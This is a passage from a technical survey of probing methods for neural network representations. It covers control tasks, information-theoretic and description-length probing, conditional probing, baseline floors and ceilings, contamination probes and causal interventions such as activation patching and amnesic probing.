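A control task tests only for the shortcut defined by the types to which it assigns random labels. Assigning random labels to words measures how well a probe can exploit word identity, but a probe may also exploit position, for instance if early moves in a game or early steps in an argument tend to have the same label.

To measure this, the evaluator can treat each position as a type. In Othello, each move number would get a random label that stays the same in all games. Move numbers recur in every game, so the ceiling is close to 100%. Even a linear probe may come near it. With 60 move numbers and activations of several hundred dimensions, a linear probe can fit any assignment of labels, provided the average activations at the 60 moves don't lie in a space of fewer dimensions. A high control score would show that position is available to the probe, but not that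 the probe used it for the real target. By contrast, the shuffle within positions that Mehrafarin and Konstas used measures how much position helps with the real labels.

Hewitt and Liang's control for dependency edges mixes the two kinds. To follow the rule "pick the last word", a probe has to memorize which words have that rule and also detect which word comes last. A probe that is good at memorizing words may therefore still get a low control score because position is hard to read from the representation.

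The best type to tie control labels to depends on the data. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and tied the control labels to the last word before the verb. This was sensible because guessing from that word alone was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the majority baseline.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that evaluators should prefer weak probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the target *T* and the representation *R*, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about *T* from knowing *R*:

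$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the entropy of the target, its uncertainty in bits before anyone looks at the representation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a probe's cross-entropy on held-out data estimates it from above:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here *p* stands for the true probabilities of the labels given the representation, and *q* for the probe's. The KL divergence is the average extra cost of using *q* instead of *p*, and is never negative. It follows that

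$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

For English parts of speech, the entropy was 3.61 bits, and the best of 50 MLP probes on a multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the representation holds at least 3.38 bits of information about the target. A smaller probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would give a lower bound of 3.11 bits, which would also be correct but further from the true value. On this view, the evaluator should use the best probe available, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

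The mathematics is sound, but the quantity is less useful than it looks. If BERT's representations are lossless, they hold exactly as much information about the target as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure a property of English and nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues say so, and propose that researchers work out how to measure ease of extraction, but don't attempt this themselves. Evaluators who restrict their probes usually want to measure ease of extraction already, so a weak probe is a valid choice for them rather than a poor estimate of the total information, provided they say which kind of probe they used.

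They also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, even though people have to memorize a good deal to learn a language. This objection is somewhat persuasive for parts of speech, where knowing that "dog" is a noun is part of the knowledge under study. It is less persuasive when the question is whether the network or the probe did the memorizing.

### Control functions

In place of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels and degrade the representation. A control function *c* replaces each vector with something simpler, in their case a fixed vector for the word regardless of context. The gain is the information that this removes:

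$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

They estimated the gain by training separate probes on BERT's vectors and on the simpler vectors, in eleven languages. With fastText vectors (fixed vectors built from a word and its parts) as the control, the gain for English parts of speech was 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The gain for parts of speech was positive in only five languages, and the largest was 8.8%, in Korean. For the grammatical relation between two linked words, which depends more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven languages and reached 12.2% in English.

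In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because *c*(*R*) is computed from *R* and can't contain information that *R* lacks. But the estimate also includes the difference between the two probes' KL terms, so it can be negative, and the probe on BERT's vectors evidently fitted less well.

The choice of control function matters for the same reason. Another control function used vectors that start out random and are learned along with the probe. These identify the word just as fastText vectors do, so in theory they hold the same information about its part of speech. With this control, the gain rose from 4.4% to 11.4% for English and from −3.5% to 31.4% for Tamil. A probe can apply what it has learned to a new word if the word's fastText vector resembles those of known words, but random vectors lack this similarity. So even estimates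 meant to measure the amount of information partly measure how easy it is to learn from limited data.

### Are the two criteria equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the representation holds and what the probe learns. Combining the equations above gives

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

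so a probe can have a low loss because the representation is informative or because the probe fits well. They then argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent if both use cross-entropy. Write $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}}$ for the probe's misfit on the real task, $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{labels}}$ for its misfit on random labels and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{vectors}}$ for its misfit on the degraded vectors. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

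$$\text{control task:}\quad I(T;R) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{labels}} + \text{constant}$$

$$\text{control function:}\quad G - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{vectors}}$$

Each difference contains an error made of two KL terms, and this error is small if the probe fits the real and control data about equally well. Zhu and Rudzicz show that, with perfect randomization, the two errors differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe.

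That last step assumes the random labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, since each word keeps its label and the representation identifies the word. For their control, $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{labels}}$ reflects how badly the probe memorizes words, which is what selectivity is meant to detect. It also varies a great deal between probes, whose accuracies on the part-of-speech control task ranged from 64.0% to 94.1%. If the labels were independent, accuracy on the control task would stay at chance, and the control would have the same defect as the random letters in *Cosine Misleads*.

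Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment doesn't support equivalence either. They trained probes for parts of speech in English, French and Spanish with over 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked the combinations by selectivity and by gain. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, although the abstract reports that the results "highly agree". Zhu and Rudzicz call these correlations high because they match those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion. But those were also low, between 0.06 and 0.18, so the comparison shows only that all the rankings were nearly unrelated. Many settings may have scored so similarly that chance decided their order. Both criteria supported some broad advice, such as preferring smaller probes and a little weight decay, but one can't substitute for the other.

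### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure of the ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues ask for. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label. A good probe lets Alice send the labels in fewer bits, but getting the probe to Bob also takes bits. The description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe.

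With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on its design, its training procedure and its random seed, and then:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels at the full price of log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next, larger block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

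Call the blocks $B_1, \dots, B_M$, with $n_1$ examples in the first. The total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{M} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

where $h_i$ is the representation of example *i*, $y_i$ is its label, and $q_{j-1}$ stands for the probabilities from the probe trained on the first *j* − 1 blocks. Each inner sum is that probe's total loss, in bits, on a block that it hasn't trained on yet.

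The table shows invented code lengths, in bits per label, for a real target and a control task on 1,000 examples with four possible labels.

| Block | Examples already sent | Real | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Last 600 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total bits | | 430 | 1,140 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 2,000 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 examples might be equally accurate on the real and random labels, but the real labels take far fewer bits to encode because a probe can learn their pattern from a few examples. Random labels have no pattern across words, so a probe must be trained on each word before it can predict that word's label.

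Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's tasks and the two-layer MLP. On ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector doesn't depend on context, accuracy was higher for the control labels (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%). The description length was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the control labels. They conclude that description length gives the right answer here and that accuracy is wrong. "Wrong" is slightly too strong, since no probe can resolve words with several parts of speech without context, and the control task gives each word only one label. But description length does show that the probe learned the real labels from fewer examples, which accuracy can't show.

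Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten MLPs of different sizes and depths, accuracy on the input layer was higher for the control in eight, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten. Voita and Titov also measured length with a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and uses more bits for those that need more precision. Training this probe removes units that would add more to the code length than they save. On the first layer above the input, it kept 55 and 35 inputs to its second and third layers of weights for real parts of speech, compared with 272 and 260 for the control. The two codes gave similar lengths, and the online code is easier to run because it uses ordinary probes. With Voita and Titov's blocks, which start at 0.1% of the data and roughly double in size, the online code requires training ten probes on sets that add up to about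 one full dataset.

Description length, like accuracy, ranks ELMo's first layer above its second when the control task is ignored. Real parts of speech took 96 kilobits on the first layer and 115 on the second, so they were easier to learn from the first. Control labels took 515 and 717 kilobits. If the evaluator subtracts the real length from the control length, the difference is larger for the second layer, which therefore ranks higher, as it does by selectivity.

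The code length depends on the amount of data, the blocks and the kind of probe, so code lengths are comparable only when these are the same. Related items still need to be kept together, so with Othello data each block should consist of whole games. A probe may still achieve a short code for parts of speech mostly by using word identity. The evaluator can check this by comparing the code length with that for the input layer. The input layer's code was 173 kilobits, compared with 96 for the layer above.

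## Comparing the score with what the input already gives away

A control task measures how well a probe can memorize random labels, but a probe can also score well because the real labels are easy to predict from the input. A control task can't detect this, because its labels are unrelated to the input's content.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2-Chat for the user's age group. Their best probe was right 98% of the time. The four age groups were equally common, so a probe trained on randomly assigned age groups would be right on about 25% of new conversations, giving a high selectivity of 73 points. But a classifier that Garg trained only on the words and letter sequences in those conversations was also right 98% of the time.

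### The same probe on an untrained network

If a probe does about as well on a copy of the network with random weights as on the trained network, its score is no evidence that the network learned anything about the target during training. Méloux and colleagues' sentiment probes on BERT did about as well on both.

Li and colleagues made the comparison for Othello with both kinds of probe. Training lowered the linear probe's best error rate only from 26.7% to 20.4%, but it lowered the MLP's from 25.4% to 1.7%. The MLP's errors on the untrained network are also evidence that the probe wasn't working out the board by itself. If it could do that from the moves, it should have managed it there too, but it got a quarter of the squares wrong. (The argument isn't airtight, because random layers may scramble the moves and make them harder to use.)

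This baseline depends heavily on how the evaluator trains the probe. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 34 to 37% for a linear probe on an untrained copy of the network, whereas Li and colleagues' error rates imply 71 to 73%. With three labels, random guessing is right a third of the time, so Nanda and colleagues' baseline probe may not have trained properly. Without using a network, Nanda and colleagues also got 61.8% accuracy by always choosing the most likely content for each square at each move. Training the network seems to raise the best linear probe's accuracy by more than 60 points over Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline, but by only about 26 over Li and colleagues'.

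### A probe on the input itself

The evaluator can also train a probe on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, or on simple features of it. This tests whether the target was already easy to read before the network processed the input.

An input baseline can be stronger than an untrained network. Garg built one for Othello from the list of moves. It records which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never works out which discs later moves turned over. It was right on 80% of squares. Li and colleagues' best linear probe for black, white and empty was right on 79.6%, about six points better than on the untrained network, but no better than a predictor that ignores the game's main rule. (The test positions differ, but both sets come from random legal games.)

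For text, a common baseline is a classifier trained on counts of n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or letters. It can learn that certain words go with certain labels, but it contains no information about the world beyond what is in its training examples.

### What the representation adds to a baseline

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can be misleading if the two are right about different examples. Suppose each word's most common part of speech is correct 90% of the time, and a layer of the network encodes the part of speech only for the other 10%. The baseline, a probe on word identity, scores 90%, while a probe on the layer might score 25%. The difference would then be −65 points, even though the layer encodes the part of speech in exactly the cases the baseline gets wrong.

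Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both. Write *B* for the baseline's vector and *R* for the representation. They train one probe on the two vectors joined end to end and another on *B* joined to a vector of zeros, then subtract:

$$\text{score}([B; R]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

In the example, a probe with both vectors could reach 100%, so the representation adds 10 points. If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates

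$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear probes, can reach. Unlike mutual information, $\mathcal{V}$-information can increase from layer to layer as the network makes information easier to extract.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, using its input layer as the baseline and linear probes throughout. For coarse part-of-speech labels, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above the input and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In Hewitt and Liang's study, selectivity had put the second layer ahead, perhaps because words are harder to identify there. When the probe also receives the word's identity, the first layer still leads, but only slightly. That lead may not be reliable,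 because errors of about 0.01 bits seem to be normal. For sentiment, the first layer's conditional score was 0.17 bits and its subtracted score 0.18, although in theory the conditional score can't be the lower of the two, because a probe can always ignore *B*.

The choice of method mattered more on RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the input embeddings fades, while the part that depends on context persists into much later layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods led to the same conclusions.

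RoBERTa's input embeddings are learned during training, so measuring what training adds requires a baseline from outside the network. Using the embeddings as the baseline instead shows what context adds to a word.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* adds an upper limit to this comparison. The evaluator first declares a target *T*, the full input *I*, and some restricted information *O* that is part of the input or computed from it. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from *O*, and the ceiling is the best that any could reach from *I*:

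$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The numerators are the mean squared errors that remain when a perfect predictor has used all of *O* or all of *I*. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

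A score of 0 means the probe predicts no better than the restricted information allows, and a score of 1 means it predicts as well as the input allows. For classification, Garg uses accuracy in place of R². In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both limits by fitting several kinds of model to *O* and to *I* and scoring the best one for each on held-out data.

Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a target that depended partly on biological variation between cells and partly on sequencing depth, which is roughly how many molecules the machine counted in each cell. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but depth alone gave 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

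### Two ways for headroom to vanish

Suppose the target is *T* = *f*(*O*, *Z*), where *O* is part of the input and *Z* is a hidden quantity, and the rest of the input, *X*, provides evidence about *Z*.

If *T* hardly depends on *Z*, the floor rises towards the ceiling, because *O* alone is enough to predict *T*. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If changing *Z* by one unit changes *T* by at most *L*, which may depend on *O*, then

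$$\text{headroom} \le \frac{E[L^2\, \mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

If *X* provides little evidence about *Z*, the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg calls this weak identification. If *T* varies by at most *M* as *Z* changes, then

$$\text{headroom} \le \frac{M^2\, I(X; Z \mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

where *I*(*X*; *Z* | *O*) is the mutual information between *X* and *Z* once *O* is known, measured with natural logarithms. When the headroom is close to zero, even a high probe score is no evidence that the network inferred *Z*.

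### A lower score from the same share

Garg tested these ideas on small transformers that combine the results of 32 simulated studies. Each study reports an estimate of an effect and the variance of its sampling error, $\sigma_i^2$. The true effect also varies from study to study, with a variance τ² that the network never receives. To combine the estimates well, the network should weight each study by $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so it has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates are scattered. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight,

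$$T = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The restricted information was the sampling variances alone, and the full information also included the estimates. Garg generated the data, so Garg could calculate both limits exactly. The experiment then used data in which sampling error, rather than real variation between studies, caused most of the scatter.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
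| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 in the shifted data mostly because the estimates there contain much less information about τ². The best possible R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of it. This suggests weak identification rather than damage to the representation. When Garg probed for τ² itself, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the share of the best possible R² went from 84% to 85%.

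With linear probes throughout, adding the representation to the sampling variances raised R² by 0.58 on the original data and by 0.31 on the shifted data. Each gain was 95% of the largest gain a linear model could have achieved. Without that comparison, the smaller gain from conditional probing on the shifted data would have looked like damage to the representation.

However, the network's own predictions got worse. On the original data, the largest network's error was 3% above that of an ideal predictor that knows τ², and on the shifted data it was about twice as high. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the network has to infer τ², and Garg doesn't calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ². The probe results show that the network's representations still contained information about τ² in proportion to the evidence, but they don't show that the network handled the new data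 equally well.

### Four published claims

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known probing results, using only simple descriptions of the input, such as n-grams. For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg couldn't estimate the ceilings for the others and set them to 1.

| Target and probe | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places, Llama-2-70B (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
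| US places, Llama-2-70B (R²) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City places, Llama-2-70B (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello, black/white/empty, MLP | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations, 70B | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Truth, from cities to negated translations, 70B | 0.50 | 0.99 | 98% |
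| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 14% |

### Places: the world and New York City

For world places, a baseline that predicts location from runs of two to four letters in each name reaches an R² of 0.61, about two-thirds of the raw scores of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. The probes close 70 to 77% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score of 1, which is good evidence that Llama-2 contributes knowledge that the names don't supply.

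The New York City scores provide no such evidence. The spelling floor is 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The probe on the smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.22, below the floor, and the probe on the largest scored 0.36, within the interval. Because the largest model did best on this dataset, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. But larger models may just make better use of the boroughs and numbers that many of the names contain.

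One of Gurnee and Tegmark's tests supports this reading. They trained probes with one country or borough left out. For each place, they then measured the fraction of all predicted locations that were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. When a country was left out, the error for its places rose from about 0.07 to 0.16–0.17, still far better than chance. When a borough was left out, the error rose from 0.26–0.33 to 0.43–0.47, close to chance.

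Gurnee and Tegmark's results for dates also look different when compared with a floor based on spelling. For the release dates of songs, films and books, spelling gives an R² of only 0.16, and the probe on the largest model closes 86% of the gap between that and a perfect R² of 1. For the death years of historical figures, spelling gives 0.60, and the same model's probe closes 58% of the gap.

### Othello: what turning discs over adds

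Garg's Othello floor leaves out only one thing that determines the board, which is the turning over of discs. The headroom above it therefore measures how much of the effect of those flips the probe can read. Garg retrained the probes on Li and colleagues' network. With absolute colours, the linear probe was right on 74% of squares, so its normalized score is

$$U = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30$$

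A negative score doesn't mean the network lacks the information. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", which make the target linear, a linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom.

Much of the −0.30 comes from an unequal comparison. Garg's floor of 0.80 comes from gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method, while the probe is linear. Using a linear model for the floor too lowers it to 0.76 and changes the score to −0.07, but the conclusion is the same. Adding the activations to a linear probe that already had the disc placements lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points for absolute colours and raised it by 18 points for relative ones.

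The 45% for the MLP probe is probably too low. Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study, and it classified 89% of squares correctly. Li and colleagues' MLP classified 98.3% correctly, which would close over 90% of the gap between the same baseline and perfect accuracy.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on Llama-2 activations to tell true statements from false ones. They built separate datasets from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "*x* is larger than *y*" with the numbers written as words, and made negated versions by inserting "not". If a probe trained on one dataset also works on another, it is less likely to depend on the first dataset's vocabulary or sentence structure.

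Within most of these datasets, Garg's n-gram classifier did little better than guessing, but on the number comparisons it set a floor of 0.97 to 0.99. A linear classifier can learn a weight for each number word, and word pairs such as "than seventy" reveal which number comes second. High probe scores within the number-comparison datasets are therefore uninformative.

Transfer between datasets is much better evidence. When trained on number comparisons in both directions and tested on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the n-gram classifier was right 49% of the time, while the probes on the two larger models were right 97% of the time. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated statements about translations, the classifier scored 50%, while the probes scored 96% and 99%.

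The probes may be detecting how probable a text is, which an n-gram baseline can't rule out. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text, then using them to classify statements as true or false. Those probes did well on the translations, where truth and the probability assigned by Llama-2-70B have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. For negated translations it is −0.89, because after a negation such as "The city of Paris is not in", "France" is a likely next word even though it makes the statement false. Success on the negated translations is therefore stronger evidence of a truth signal than success on the plain ones. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from similar properties, such as being commonly believed.

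Some probes failed to transfer from "larger than" statements to "smaller than" statements. A classifier that has learned "larger than" from n-grams gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same numbers now have the opposite label, so the floor is 0. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, which suggests that it had learned much the same rule. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, about chance. Garg doesn't normalize scores when the floor is far below chance, because recovering "headroom" above zero accuracy would mean little.

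Representing whether statements are true could help a network predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts and later developed a linear separation between true and false statements, which helped it predict the text that followed.

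### The user's age, gender and status

Chen and colleagues generated their conversations by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The prompts asked for conversations that reflected the attribute, so the wording unsurprisingly reveals it. All four published accuracies lie within the 95% interval of the n-gram floor. The floor is just as high when the classifier reads only the user's side of the conversation.

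The accuracy of Chen and colleagues' probe generally rises with depth, but this is weak support for their argument that the probe isn't simply picking up the raw text. They probed the last token of a fixed phrase added to each conversation, "I think the age of this user is". Before the first layer, this token has the same vector in every conversation, so a probe can do no better than chance. Accuracy has to rise as the layers bring information to that position, even if the information is only which words the user wrote.

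These results don't rule out that the model represents its user. A harder split between training and test data would be more informative. When Garg trained the n-gram classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. A probe could more easily outperform the classifier on that split, but Chen and colleagues trained and tested theirs on a mixture of both sources.

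### Choosing and estimating the limits

The share of headroom a probe recovers depends on which simple predictor the evaluator uses as the floor. Garg tried three floors for Othello, each with more information than the last. A predictor given only the square and the move number scores 0.62, which matches Nanda and colleagues' 61.8%. Adding whether the square was among the last four moves, and its distance from the last move, raises the score to 0.66, and the full record of placements raises it to 0.80. The same MLP probe recovers 72%, 68% and 45% of the headroom above these floors. For places, if the floor were Barenholtz's predictor of latitude from the country alone, every Llama-2 probe would recover a negative share of the headroom. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting several floors when there is no obvious choice.

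Both limits are also easy to underestimate, and underestimating either one inflates the result. In the experiment with simulated studies, the exact ceiling on the original data was 0.82, but a linear model of the full input reached only 0.63. A linear probe with an R² of 0.60 recovers 95% of the headroom if the linear model sets the ceiling, but 73% if the exact ceiling is used.

For the published language-model probes, setting the ceiling to 1 makes a positive share too low, because some names don't identify a single place. The floor is probably too low, since a text classifier with better features or more training data would predict more, and this makes the share too high. If the true floor for world places were 0.75 instead of 0.61, the largest model's share would fall from 77% to 64%. Garg therefore treats these shares as approximate.

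The share is unstable when the headroom is small. For a probe with an accuracy of 0.98, lowering the floor from 0.98 to 0.97 raises the share from 0 to 33%. Comparing raw accuracies is safer for the user attributes.

### Probes for benchmark contamination

Surface features cause the same problem when evaluators use probes to find out whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions in training. Such contamination can inflate the model's test scores. The evaluator trains a probe to separate suspect items from items the model can't have seen, hoping it detects familiarity. *Excess Separability* reports that Liu and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on Wikipedia text from before and after a training cutoff. But Das and colleagues showed that a classifier with no access to the model can separate such sets very well, because older and newer articles differ in topic and style. Liu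 and colleagues' probe scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where both sets of items came from one dataset.

*Excess Separability* compares the probe with a classifier that uses letter sequences, simple statistics such as length, averaged input embeddings, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model gives to the text. The obvious test, whether the probe's accuracy at its best layer exceeds the classifier's, can produce many false alarms. In simulations without any contamination, the false alarm rate was 3% when the classifier had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. With limited data, the extra features made the classifier harder to fit, so its accuracy, which the probe had to exceed, fell from 65% to 57%.

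The paper's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. It gives each layer a weight $w_\ell$, with the weights adding up to zero, so the classifier's accuracy cancels out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - A_{\text{text}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ and $A_{\text{text}}$ is the classifier's. Surface differences can also be easier to decode at some layers than at others. To correct for this, the method splits the unseen items into two groups that differ on the surface, trains probes to tell them apart, and subtracts the resulting pattern across layers.

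On real models this correction was too noisy. Repeating it with different splits changed the result by 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as shuffling the labels did. Accounting for that variation raised the only significant *p*-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method found no contamination in any model, including those researchers had contaminated on purpose, so a negative result from it is weak evidence that a model is clean.

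## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

The Llama-2 probes for world places beat the spelling baseline by a wide margin, so at least part of their score came from the network. But even a well-controlled score can't show whether later layers use the information the probe reads. Researchers have tested this by changing the network's training task or its activations.

### Decodable without being needed

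Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. They built one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on the same number of examples from the full dataset. The table gives probe accuracy for one of their four architectures, a recurrent network whose states they averaged over the sentence. The majority baseline is 50%.

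| Property | Trained on mixed examples | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four architectures and three properties, the largest gap was 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 60% and 71%, but holding the property constant still made almost no difference.

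The filtering was imperfect, since the automatic labels matched those of an existing benchmark only 88 to 89% of the time. A synthetic test avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe predicted whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the letter had nothing to do with the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

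### Removing, adding and swapping

In all three interventions, the evaluator edits the activations at one layer during a run, and the remaining layers compute the output from the edited activations. The edit must be made to the same activations the probe reads.

To remove a direction, the evaluator scales the probe's weight vector to length one, calls it *w*, and subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

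$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

The original probe now gives the same output for every input. As a control, the evaluator removes a random direction along which the activations vary about as much as along the probe's direction, because removing a direction with little variation has little effect. If the evaluator removed several directions, the control is to remove the same number of random ones.

To add a direction, the evaluator chooses a strength α and computes

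$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Positive and negative α should push the output in opposite directions. Zhu, Dai and Sui moved activations along their number direction in this way, and Bush and colleagues used their Sokoban probes' vectors to redirect the player. The control is to add a random direction with the same length, which can also affect the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of an output category labelled "social" by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The probe direction still beat it by 18 to 34 points, but one random direction gives little idea of how much such effects vary. Matching the lengths also matters. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) scales each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which gives the random directions a smaller push than the probe's.

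Swapping, also called activation patching, uses two inputs with different values of the target:

1. Run the network on input A and save the activation at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run it on input B, but replace the activation at the same place with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output moves from B's answer towards A's.

If ℓ is the network's raw score for A's answer, the recovery is

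$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{swapped}} - \ell_B}{\ell_A - \ell_B}$$

For example, if the score is 6 on A, 2 on B and 5 after the swap, *r* is 0.75. Swapping the whole vector also transfers everything else that it holds, so a high *r* does not implicate the probe's direction. To test that direction, the evaluator can swap only the part along it:

$$h_B' = h_B + w\,w^\top(h_A - h_B)$$

One control swaps the part of the activation along a random direction instead. Another takes the activation from an input that has the same target value as B but differs in other ways. This swap should not change the answer.

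### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. They removed each property with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove every direction in the classifier's weight matrix.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until its accuracy is within a point of the majority baseline.
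4. Pass the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

The table gives their results for the last layer when the input included the word that BERT had to predict. Before any removal, word accuracy was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
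| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
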